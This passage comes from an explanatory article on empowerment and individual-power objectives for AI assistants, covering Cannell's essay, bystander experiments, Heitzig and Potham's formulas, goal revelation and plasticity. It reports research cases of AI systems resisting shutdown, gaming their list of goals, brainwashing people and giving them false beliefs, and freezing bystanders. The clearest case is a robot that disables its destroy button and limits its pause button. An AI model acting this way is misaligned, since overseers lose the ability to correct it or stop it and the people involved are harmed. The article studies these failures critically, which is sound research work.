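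78% of participants said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant (p = 0.015), and 61% found its suggestions more relevant, though the relevance result was not statistically significant. Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative difference of 31%. They deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.9 with the other assistant.

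The 78% who preferred Empower were 14 of only 18 people. A 95% confidence interval for the share of similar programmers who would prefer it runs from about 52% to 94%, so a majority probably would, but possibly a narrow one. The reported p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. For acceptance rates, Ellis and colleagues report p = 0.0002, which is roughly what a test would give if it treated all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent. Suggestions to the same person are not independent, so this result is less certain than it looks.

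Participants may also have preferred Empower simply because it made fewer suggestions (208 per person compared with 333) and they were about half as long. An assistant that made equally few and short suggestions at arbitrary points might have been just as popular, but the study did not include one. Ellis and colleagues also don't report whether people got further with the problem or could do more afterwards. The study supports the claim that programmers like a restrained autocomplete on short exercises, but it doesn't establish that the assistant raised anyone's empowerment or that the method would work for an assistant that carries out whole projects on its own.

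### Cannell's proposal

All three methods treat empowerment as a way to be useful in a particular task. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, went further in a 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that empowerment could be nearly the whole objective of a powerful AI. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost all long-term goals call for the same means. If that is right, an AI can serve people's long-term goals without knowing what those goals are. He concludes that "Safe AI does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values."

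Cannell then compares two AI systems, each with a detailed model of the world that includes itself and people. One predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those that give it the most empowerment. The other does the same but picks those that give people the most empowerment. In his view, the systems differ only in whose empowerment they maximise, so most technical obstacles to the altruistic one apply equally to the selfish one. For the same reason, both would start by gathering resources, and he concedes that it would be hard to tell from an AI's behaviour which kind it was.

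He adds that trying to teach an AI our specific values might be dangerous. He thinks the values least related to empowerment are the most likely to change as people change, and that an AI that fixed them in place could do great harm.

Cannell cites early evidence from experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and two colleagues with an assistant that tries to maximise the number of states another agent can reach. On a grid, the assistant opened a door for the other agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way of a tunnel that led to a large reward. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside a tunnel has few options. An assistant that doesn't look far enough ahead can therefore obstruct the agent it is meant to help, and for people it may need to look decades ahead.

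In one of several objections posted under the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that people want fun and freedom from suffering as ends in themselves. Evolution may have given us these desires because they tended to increase our ancestors' options, but that doesn't make options what we really want. An AI with an empowerment objective would then pursue different things for us than we want for ourselves. Cannell replied that raising a person's empowerment today is the same as serving her long-term values, whatever they are. He accepted that she would give up some short-term benefits, and suggested that the AI learn her short-term preferences directly and use empowerment for the long term. He also thinks much of fun is related to empowerment, as in video games.

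Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that such an AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. For example, an assistant would give its owner Salge and colleagues' corkscrew, but it would have a reason to stop her from opening her last bottle, since that would use up an option. Cannell agreed that a long-term view favours saving over spending. The AI could give the near future more weight, to match how the person herself weighs it, but he warned that doing this too much would undermine the convergence his argument depends on.

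The objection about saving is the more damaging one because different goals converge on the same means only while the person is still preparing. Eventually she has to give up options to get something she wants, and the AI can't work out from the formula for empowerment when to do that or which options to give up. It has to get that information from the learned model of her preferences, which the proposal was supposed to make less important. Myers and colleagues raise the same problem for their own method, using the example of having a child. Parents have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but people wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them from becoming parents. Some researchers have instead proposed measures based on how many of her possible goals a person could attain.

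Byrnes also worried about the AI changing what people want. If it spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to someone on Tuesday, she benefits. But if it spends Monday brainwashing her to be more hungry for power, she may also be more effective from Tuesday onwards, and he did not see how the formula would distinguish the two cases. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than humans would find it more effective to create the wealth itself. That is a reason to expect little brainwashing, but it doesn't show that the objective would rule it out. In his essay, Cannell accepts that people's minds could eventually become the limit on their empowerment and that the AI would then try to change their minds, though he thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest. Byrnes replied to this line of argument that the values unrelated to empowerment are the ones that determine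 whether the future is worth having.

Byrnes also questioned whether an AI would have a usable concept of empowerment. He has one himself, but he has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He suggested that researchers write down the formula and train the AI on many worked examples. Cannell replied that he meant a measure built in as the AI's core objective, not a concept picked up from ordinary language. Somebody would still have to choose the sensors, time horizon and set of actions.

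### Harm to bystanders

Cannell's essay leaves open whom the AI should empower, and suggests that this could extend to all of humanity. A personal assistant normally serves one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to someone else in the same space.

Their worlds were grids of five by five cells with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal, and whenever one of them reached it, a new goal appeared elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to help the user reach the goal it inferred. Neither objective took the bystander into account. The researchers then calculated

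loss = bystander's empowerment with an assistant that acts at random − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

They added up empowerment over the whole episode and counted a layout as disempowering if the loss was above zero. The table gives the share of the 100 layouts that were disempowering for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
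|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull them built a narrow passage and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because moving it would not have helped the user.

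The objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. In the extreme, this would leave the user in a world where nobody else could affect anything. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The bystander was therefore protected by a modelling assumption rather than by any weight on its interests. If the calculation had treated freezing as a way to make the user's results more reliable, the assistant could have had more reason to freeze the bystander.

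These percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, but not how much. They also depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which pushes boxes around and may free a trapped bystander by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander in the corner would have lost nothing. The layouts were small and always started with the user boxed in, so the rates don't predict how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The results show that an assistant can reduce someone's influence even when its objective doesn't refer to that person, and that the choice of objective matters more when the assistant is more capable.

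Yang and colleagues tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment as a remedy. They tested it on 110 further layouts, where the walkers had to pick up a key before entering the goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached its goals more often and the user less often.

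The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues see no objective way to choose the weights. The assistant would also need to know what actions every bystander could take, which is unrealistic in a busy place. And someone who buys an assistant may not want one that slows her down for the sake of strangers.

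## Having influence and being able to reach one's goals

The assistants that Du, Myers and their colleagues built try to increase a person's influence over what happens, regardless of what she could use it for. By this measure, a switch that visibly moves a grain of sand is worth as much as one that turns on the heating. Most places offer far more useless influence than useful influence. People care whether a room is clean and almost never where each particle of dust is, but the dust has vastly more distinguishable arrangements. An assistant that maximises empowerment could therefore score higher by giving someone control over the dust than over whether the room is clean.

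### Counting the goals a person could reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed measuring how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals. The idea draws partly on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who judged welfare by what people are able to do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) extended the theory and derived much of it from axioms.

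In their theory, a goal is a set of states of the world that would count as success, such as all the states in which the person is at home. Her capability for goal g in state s is:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

If the interaction ends without success, C is 0. The result is the probability that she would reach the goal, with a small deduction for delay. With γ = 0.99, a goal that she would certainly reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90. The calculation assumes that she is pursuing g, and the AI repeats it for every goal on a list. Her individual power combines the results:

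I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g, with ζ > 1

Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, regardless of the value of the exponent ζ. The AI needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, but it doesn't have to infer which goal she has.

### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from seven axioms. Several of them together lead to a sum. Power must rise with every capability and must not depend on the names of the goals. Adding an unreachable goal must not change power, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which of them ranks higher. Another axiom requires the ranking of situations to stay the same if a delay reduces all capabilities by the same factor, so each capability C can enter the sum only as C raised to some exponent. The logarithm is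 needed because power must add up across unrelated situations. For example, a lamp switch and a radio switch together offer 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, and the logarithm turns this into 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

The axioms for capability settle less. They allow a whole family of formulas, from which Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest for practical reasons.

The exponent must exceed 1 to satisfy an axiom that gives more weight to reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in all. Both have 1 bit of empowerment. The second person has a capability of 0.5 for each of four goals. With an exponent of 1, she would also have 1 bit of individual power, but with an exponent of 2, her squared capabilities add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits.

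Variety can still outweigh reliability. An eight-way device that hits its target 60% of the time has less empowerment than a perfect two-way switch, but with an exponent of 2 it has more individual power, log₂ (8 × 0.36) = 1.53 bits compared with the switch's 1 bit. With an exponent of 3, the device has only 0.79 bits, less than the switch.

In the experiment by Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 32 of the participants favoured possibility over certainty. They chose as if the exponent were below 1, which the axiom rules out.

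Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of 2, mainly because of a symmetry. Someone who can choose any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If a wheel of fortune picks the outcome instead, each goal has a capability of 1/8, and an exponent of 2 gives −3 bits. They interpret this as chance having all the power. The argument doesn't fit well with their rule that every state, including the present one, must satisfy at least one goal, because under that rule individual power can't be negative.

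### What the person knows and how well she chooses

Empowerment assumes an ideal sender who knows exactly what each action does, whereas individual power depends on a model of a particular kind of person. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the AI first predicts what the person would do to reach a goal. She sometimes acts from habit, and otherwise compares her options and tends to pick the better ones. She expects other people to follow social norms and assumes the AI will do the worst thing it has not ruled out. The AI then calculates how often this behaviour would succeed, given what it expects everyone, including itself, to do.

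Because the model allows for mistakes, more options are not always better. Suppose someone chooses from a menu and is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as each of the others. The table shows her empowerment and her individual power with an exponent of 2.

| Options | Chance of picking the one she wants | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 bits | 1.80 bits |
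| 19 | 53% | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 1.50 bits |

Nineteen is the best number of options for her, and she has less power with a hundred than with five. An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options.

The possibility of mistakes also gives the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants one of two tasks done, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, her capability for each task is 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, her capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the extra delay would reduce her capability more than the extra accuracy would raise it.

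The assistant also gains from explaining itself. Suppose it is a robot that can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot commits to a meaning for each button and labels them, she can get whichever task she wants, and her power is close to 1 bit. If the robot just does A, her power is 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't tell her which is which, she can only guess, so her capability for each task is 0.5 and her power is −1 bit. Her empowerment is 1 bit with or without the labels. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they modeled the person as pessimistic about the robot to give it this incentive, not because people really think that way.

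Individual power also partly answers Charlie Steiner's objection that an AI maximising empowerment would have people save and never spend. If an assistant always stopped its owner from opening her last bottle, her capability for drinking it would be zero, so the assistant has to let her use her options. If it also values her later power, it may still delay an irreversible action by asking her to confirm again, because this keeps her choice open for longer.

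### Adding up power across people

An assistant that affects several people has to weigh their power against each other. Heitzig and Potham use the formula

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I), summed over people, with ξ > 0

where I is each person's individual power. With ξ = 1, a person with no power adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds ½, and an all-powerful person adds nothing. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum is better, so the assistant gains most by helping the people with the least power. Two people with 4 bits and 0 bits have an aggregate of −0.09, while two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate of 1.

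The formula is meant to protect a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, nothing the assistant gives to one can make up for reducing the other to zero. This protection is weaker in larger groups. With three people and the same ξ, the aggregate rises from −0.58 to −0.32 if one person goes from two certain options to one while the other two go from two to eight. Heitzig and Potham show that protecting one person against gains to k others requires ξ to be at least log₂ (k + 1). For a million others, this is about 20, and a person with one bit less than her neighbour then counts about a million times as much. Yang and colleagues found no objective way to weigh a user against a bystander. The new formula supplies weights, but they depend on ξ, which someone still has to choose.

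Two further steps combine P over time and over uncertain futures, with parameters that favour steady and predictable power. The AI then maximises the result only softly, usually picking actions with high scores but not always the highest. Heitzig and Potham recommend this because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and full maximisation could push those to bad extremes.

Heitzig and Potham have reported one small learning experiment. In a grid world, a simulated person stood behind a locked door, and the robot treated every open cell as a possible goal for her. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Opening the door would also have raised her empowerment, so the experiment doesn't show that the new measure works better than empowerment.

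### A chain from attainment to influence

Heitzig, Jaime Ruiz-Serra and Tomáš Gavenčiak later worked out how the two measures relate. Their November 2026 paper, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, introduces goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. If her goal G is drawn at random from N candidates and the observer sees ξ, the path of states that follows, then goal revelation is the mutual information I(G ; ξ | s). This ξ is not the weight in the formula for P.

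The paper proves the following chain, in which A stands for her actions and E for her empowerment:

B(s) ≤ I(G ; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

Individual power gives goal revelation a lower bound B. Goal revelation is at most the directed information from the person's actions to the path, which is at most her empowerment.

The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over every possible way of acting, including the way she actually acts. To make the comparison fair, Ruiz-Serra and co-authors use closed-loop empowerment over the whole path instead of only its end state.

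The middle step holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so the path can't reveal more about the goal than those actions convey. The proof needs directed information because her actions also respond to events. If she tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes, the path also reveals the toss, and directed information exceeds goal revelation. If she pursues each goal without randomness, the two are equal.

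For the first step, imagine an observer who guesses that whichever goal the person attained was the one she wanted. This works only if no path satisfies two goals, so the paper counts just the first goal she reaches. The observer is then right at least as often as she succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how uncertain a good guesser can be, turns this success rate into bits:

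B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N

Here I is individual power, h is the binary entropy function, and e is an upper limit on how often the guess is wrong. If e is no lower than the error rate of blind guessing, the lower bound is zero. If the person can attain every goal with certainty, e is 0 and goal revelation reaches its maximum of log₂ N.

High individual power therefore guarantees high goal revelation, which guarantees at least as much empowerment. The paper gives two counterexamples to the reverse claims. According to its disclosure, the AI model Claude drafted the text, derivations and code under one author's direction, but both counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

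### The toggle board

Suppose a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms, and she has four possible goals, each to enter a different room. The hall also has a board with seven on-off toggles that affect nothing else. A robot can either make the doors work and freeze the board, or make the board work and lock the doors. She has three steps.

With the board, she can flip any of the seven toggles or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable paths and 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors, she can enter one of four rooms at step one, two or three and then has to stay there, or she can wait throughout. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment gives her the board, although she then can't reach any of her goals. With the doors she can reach all of them, and goal revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. With the board it is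 zero, because she tries a locked door with the same result whatever her goal is.

The problem also occurs under the 2005 definition, which counts only end states rather than whole paths. The board then has 64 possible patterns, or 6 bits, and the doors have five possible positions, or 2.32 bits. The gap also grows with time. Over ten steps, counting paths gives 30 bits for the board and 5.36 bits for the doors.

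The example is artificial, but an assistant on a computer could easily offer hundreds of settings that nobody cares about, and the formula would reward it for each one that made a visible difference.

### The scrambled interface

The second counterexample has two goals and two controls. With the normal interface, the person gets what she aims for 90% of the time and otherwise gets a failure that is the same for both goals. An observer learns her goal when she succeeds and learns nothing about it when she fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

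Now suppose that someone swaps the controls. When she aims for the first goal, she gets the second 90% of the time, and the reverse. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal just as well, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants. Her capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0. (The first figure uses an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2 it would be 0.30.)

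The swap doesn't change empowerment either, which is 0.9 bits in both cases. Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan had noticed a similar problem in 2022, pointing out that shuffling an interface's key bindings doesn't change the information its commands carry.

In practice, a person who noticed the swap would use the other control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that she keeps acting as before. If she could learn in the model, her capability would return to 0.9. The example therefore applies best to interfaces whose faults people can't discover, or that change faster than people can learn them.

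Goal revelation may still be useful for monitoring. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors derive a second lower bound on it that companies could calculate from records of how people use a system. The calculation needs only the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursue and the average number of listed goals that an outcome satisfies. For example, if there are ten goals, people succeed 80% of the time, and a typical outcome satisfies 1.5 goals, goal revelation is at least 1.51 bits out of a possible 3.32. The bound can also be above zero if a system reliably prevents people from getting what they want, so anyone who uses it must also check the success rate. They advise against training a system on this number, because that would corrupt the measurement.

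### How often the measures agree

To compare the measures outside these designed cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose one of eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and she always chose the action most likely to produce the outcome she wanted.

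The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Noise accounted for most of what the observer couldn't learn. In a third of the states, some of it was also due to two goals sharing a best action.

Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, not half the time as the paper's comparison to a coin flip suggests. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement between the overall rankings fell as the number of actions and outcomes increased.

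They caution that the set-up favours agreement between the measures because every outcome is a goal, so the person has no useless influence, and nothing is scrambled. Adding useless influence or scrambling could reduce the relevant agreement to zero. The simulation shows that the measures can differ even under these conditions, but not how often they would differ for real assistants.

### Who writes the list of goals

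An AI can compute individual power without guessing a person's goal, but someone has to decide which goals to list. The formula counts every listed goal equally, so the result depends on how finely the list divides them. If the list has fifty kinds of coffee and only one entry for seeing one's daughter, a machine that makes every kind of coffee adds fifty times as much to the sum as a visit with her.

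Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and propose making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the toggle board would then be a problem again, because all 64 of its patterns would become goals. Individual power would be 6 bits with the board and 2.32 with the doors, the same as empowerment by the 2005 definition. They also suggest a version that counts paths instead of states, but the board would still score higher. It seems that someone must decide which influence is useless before the measure can exclude it.

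Their other suggestions reintroduce some knowledge of human goals. Designers could derive the list from language models, which have learned a lot about what people generally want. The AI could also learn what a particular person probably wants and give those goals more weight. Heitzig and Potham see this as a middle ground between an assistant that only empowers people and one that serves their inferred goals. But the more the AI learns, the more it is exposed to the errors that led researchers to avoid inferring goals.

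An AI that can influence the list of goals could also cheat by adding easy ones, which raise the score. The axioms ensure only that adding unreachable goals doesn't change it. If the AI added 1,024 trivial goals that a person can always attain, she would have at least 10 bits of individual power even if she could do nothing she cared about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues confirm that a robot maximising individual power can game its list of goals, but they leave the details and a proposed repair to a separate manuscript.

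### Trusting the model of the person

Capability depends on what a person would do if she had goals she may never have had, so no record of her behaviour can fully confirm it. An assistant with an inaccurate model of her can be either careless or overprotective. Suppose the assistant believes she is only 5 times as likely to pick the option she wants from a menu as any other, when the true figure is 20. It will offer her four options instead of nineteen, and her real power will be 1.60 bits instead of 2.40.

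The lower bound on goal revelation has the same weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the bound for the modelled person, so it applies to the real person only to the extent that the model is accurate. They suggest refining the model with data from real interactions and calculating a limit on the model's error. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models and goal lists, which they call "wishful thinking", and they ask independent researchers to look for such failures.

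Even with an accurate model, maximising individual power could produce behaviour that many people would reject. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Under most of the assumptions they tried, it disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually allows pausing, but not if it expects people to pause it too often. In a simulation where people had 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without, it enabled the pause button only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step was below about 1 in 11. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would make them less able to reach their goals.

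Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. This assumes that the formula is right, although their case for soft maximisation rests on its being incomplete. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig are more cautious and do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power would by itself be a safe objective for an AI.

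## Controlling the world and learning from it

Empowerment and individual power both measure a person's influence on the world, but not the world's influence on the person. Someone who ignores everything that happens around her can therefore score as high as someone who constantly adapts to it. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define a measure of the world's influence, called plasticity, and prove that there is a limit to how high plasticity and empowerment can be at once.

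### Influence from the world to the agent

Plasticity is how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. Abel and colleagues measure empowerment as the directed information from actions to observations, I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ), and plasticity as the same quantity in reverse. If the agent acts first at each step and then observes the result, plasticity is:

I(Oⁿ → Aⁿ) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁ ; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁), summed over t from 2 to n

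Each plasticity term measures how much past observations reveal about the next action beyond what past actions revealed. Suppose traffic lights are red half the time, at random. A driver who always obeys them has 1 bit of plasticity per light. A driver who never stops has zero, as does one who tosses a coin at every light to decide whether to stop, because the colour doesn't affect what either does.

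The observations and the actions can also come from different stretches of time. When Abel presented the work at a seminar, he gave the example of a language model, according to Hadi's account, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026). Within one conversation, the model's output may depend heavily on its input, which gives it high plasticity. Over weeks or months, its plasticity is zero if nobody updates it.

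The measure counts some behavior that involves no learning, and it misses learning that doesn't affect behavior. A frog that snaps at anything small and dark has plasticity, although its reflex never changes. A prisoner who reads history for ten years but keeps to the same daily routine learns a great deal without gaining any plasticity. Abel and colleagues suggest variants that replace the agent's actions with its internal state or its policy, and they expect the main results to carry over. In 1890, the psychologist William James described plasticity as yielding to an influence, but not all at once. The new measure doesn't require the yielding to be gradual, since an agent that copies every observation can get the highest possible score.

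Abel and colleagues define agents and environments in the same way, as anything that responds to a history of signals with a new signal. This makes the two interchangeable, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment, because her observations are his actions.

High plasticity is therefore not always good for the person who has it, and the formula doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation. A scientist who follows the evidence has high plasticity, but so does a recruit who carries out every order, and the recruit's plasticity measures the sergeant's power over him.

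### Why the two directions share a limit

James Massey and P. C. Massey proved in 2005 that directed information obeys a conservation law. With the definitions above,

I(Aⁿ ; Oⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) + I(Oⁿ → Aⁿ)

In other words, the mutual information between everything the agent did and everything it observed is the sum of its empowerment and its plasticity.

The law requires a delay in one direction. Here, an action can influence the observation at the same step, but an observation can influence only later actions. The review *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) points out that without such a delay, the two flows do not sum to the mutual information, because the link between signals at the same step is counted twice. *Directed Information* (2026) gives another version of the law that delays both flows and adds a third term for the instantaneous exchange.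 When an agent and its environment take turns and the agent goes first, that third term is part of the agent's empowerment.

Suppose a violinist and a pianist take turns playing a high or a low note, starting with the violinist. Each picks a first note at random. The violinist then repeats the pianist's note, and the pianist repeats the violinist's first note. Their parts share 2 bits of mutual information, 1 bit from each player's influence on the other.

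The limit on the sum follows in two steps. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, and the entropy of a sequence can't exceed its length times the logarithm of the number of options at each step. Therefore:

Empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(number of actions × log₂ |A|, number of observations × log₂ |O|)

Here |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations at each step. (In their preprint, Abel and colleagues count b − a steps in an interval from a to b, which is one too few and would make the bound zero for a single step.) In the duet, both limits are 2 bits, so the violinist is at the bound. For a robot with four moves and a camera that distinguishes 16 scenes, the sum over ten steps is at most 20 bits. A better camera would not raise this limit, because each move can carry only 2 bits.

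Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines whether the light is on. The lever gets more reliable from room to room, and in the last room it controls the light completely. To simplify the example slightly, suppose the lever has an "on" and an "off" position and the mouse uses both equally often. In a room where the lever and the coin each determine the light half the time, 0.19 bits of the light's 1 bit of entropy come from the lever and 0.81 from the coin. The coin's share gives the mouse something to respond to, but if the mouse ignores the light, its plasticity is zero.

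In a second version of the example, the coin's bias drifts over time. A mouse that stays in the last room can't discover this, because the coin never affects what it sees there. In the first room, the mouse gets the most information about the coin but has no influence over the light.

### What the bound allows

The theorem puts an upper bound on the sum of empowerment and plasticity, but the sum can be lower. An agent that always does the same thing has zero of both, and it could increase either without reducing the other. A tourist who learns the local language can respond to more of what people tell her and also get more done. According to Hadi, Abel stressed that agents face a dilemma only near the bound. Gaining control necessarily makes an agent less open to influence only at the bound itself, although PaperNotes' summary of *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* describes this tradeoff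 as unavoidable.

People are probably far below this bound. If actions set the limit, an agent reaches the bound only when its sequence of actions is as varied as random picks from all its options, and when all of that variety is connected to its observations. Human behaviour is much more repetitive. A pedestrian could turn in any direction at each step, but mostly keeps walking the same way.

The bound also applies only if empowerment and plasticity are measured over the same intervals. Abel and colleagues note that an agent could alternate between phases of high plasticity and phases of high empowerment. The mouse, for instance, could study the coin in the first room and then walk to the last.

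The theorem concerns a particular agent in a particular environment, so it limits the influence the agent actually exerts. Empowerment originally meant a capacity, the most influence the agent could exert. Abel and colleagues include both versions in their framework and credit the distinction to Capdepuy, but they mostly use actual influence.

The difference between capacity and actual empowerment matters when someone has control and chooses not to use it. Suppose a music player has one slow song and one fast song. The listener can choose the next song or leave it to shuffle, and she can sit or dance. She always uses shuffle, sits after a slow song and dances after a fast one. Her plasticity is 1 bit per song and her actual empowerment is zero because she never affects what plays, so the sum equals the bound of 1 bit per song. But she could choose every song, so her capacity is also 1 bit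 per song, and capacity and plasticity add up to 2 bits. The theorem therefore rules out being surprised while exercising complete control, but not while merely having the ability to exercise it.

Actual empowerment also gives an odd result for agents that follow strict rules. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The past temperatures determine its actions, so those actions add no information about the next temperature. Its actual empowerment is therefore zero, even though it keeps the house warm. A loose wire that sometimes switched the heating at random would increase its actual empowerment.

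### Two experiments with slot machines

Abel and colleagues tested the measures on a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that each pay out with a fixed probability. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each machine's value and revises it after every result. According to PaperNotes, the researchers estimated both measures by random simulation over the first five steps.

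The first experiment varied how often the agent ignored its estimates and picked a machine at random. The agent's plasticity fell as its choices became more random, and reached zero when every choice was random, because the results no longer affected what the agent did.

This surprised Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the seminar and one of the designers of the star machines, because people usually associate exploration with learning. She asked whether the tension was the same as the familiar trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Abel replied that the two are related but distinct. To explore effectively, an agent has to cause varied results, which takes empowerment, and then respond to them, which takes plasticity. A purely random agent does only the first. If one machine gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, such an agent has 0.53 bits of actual empowerment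 per choice but never benefits from it.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the agent's initial estimates and found that empowerment was higher when the estimates were more optimistic. A pessimistic agent tends to stay with the first machine that pays out, because the payout exceeds its estimate. An optimistic agent gets less than it estimated from whichever machine it tries and switches to the other, so its choices vary more and have more influence on the results. It switches in response to those results, so optimism may well raise plasticity too.

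The experiments show that the measures respond sensibly to simple changes in an agent. They don't show a trade-off between plasticity and empowerment, because the first experiment measured only plasticity and the second only empowerment.

### When the agent's actions determine every observation

Abel (2025), in a post also called *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, summarises the tension by writing that "an agent that fully controls its world cannot also be surprised by it." The extreme case follows directly from the definition of plasticity. Suppose the agent's past actions fix all its past observations. Once we know the actions, no uncertainty about the observations remains, and mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty there is to reduce:

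I(O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁ ; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁) ≤ H(O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁) = 0

Every term in the sum is zero, so plasticity is zero. By the conservation law, all the mutual information between actions and observations is empowerment. Abel and colleagues state the same result for any deterministic environment, and explain that an agent can't respond to different events if events could not have happened differently. For example, a driver in a simulator with a single fixed road steers wherever the road bends, but her plasticity is zero because the bends could not have been anywhere else.

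An agent can still learn from a deterministic world unless it already knows both the rules and the starting state. Suppose a newcomer enters a room with two switches, only one of which works the lamp. She tries the left switch and, if the lamp stays dark, uses the right one from then on. For any fixed wiring, the lamp's response is certain, so the formula gives zero plasticity even though she has learned which switch works.

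To capture what she learns, we have to treat the wiring as unknown, as if someone had tossed a coin to decide it before she arrived. The lamp's first response then carries 1 bit that her own action didn't determine, and her next choice depends on it, so her plasticity is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit however long she remains in the room. More generally, if W stands for everything the agent doesn't know about the rules and starting state of a deterministic world, then

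total plasticity ≤ H(W)

because W and the agent's own actions together determine every observation. A burglar who faces a safe with 1,024 equally likely combinations can get at most 10 bits of plasticity from it, even if he spends the rest of his life opening and closing it. A world with its own source of randomness has no such lifetime limit.

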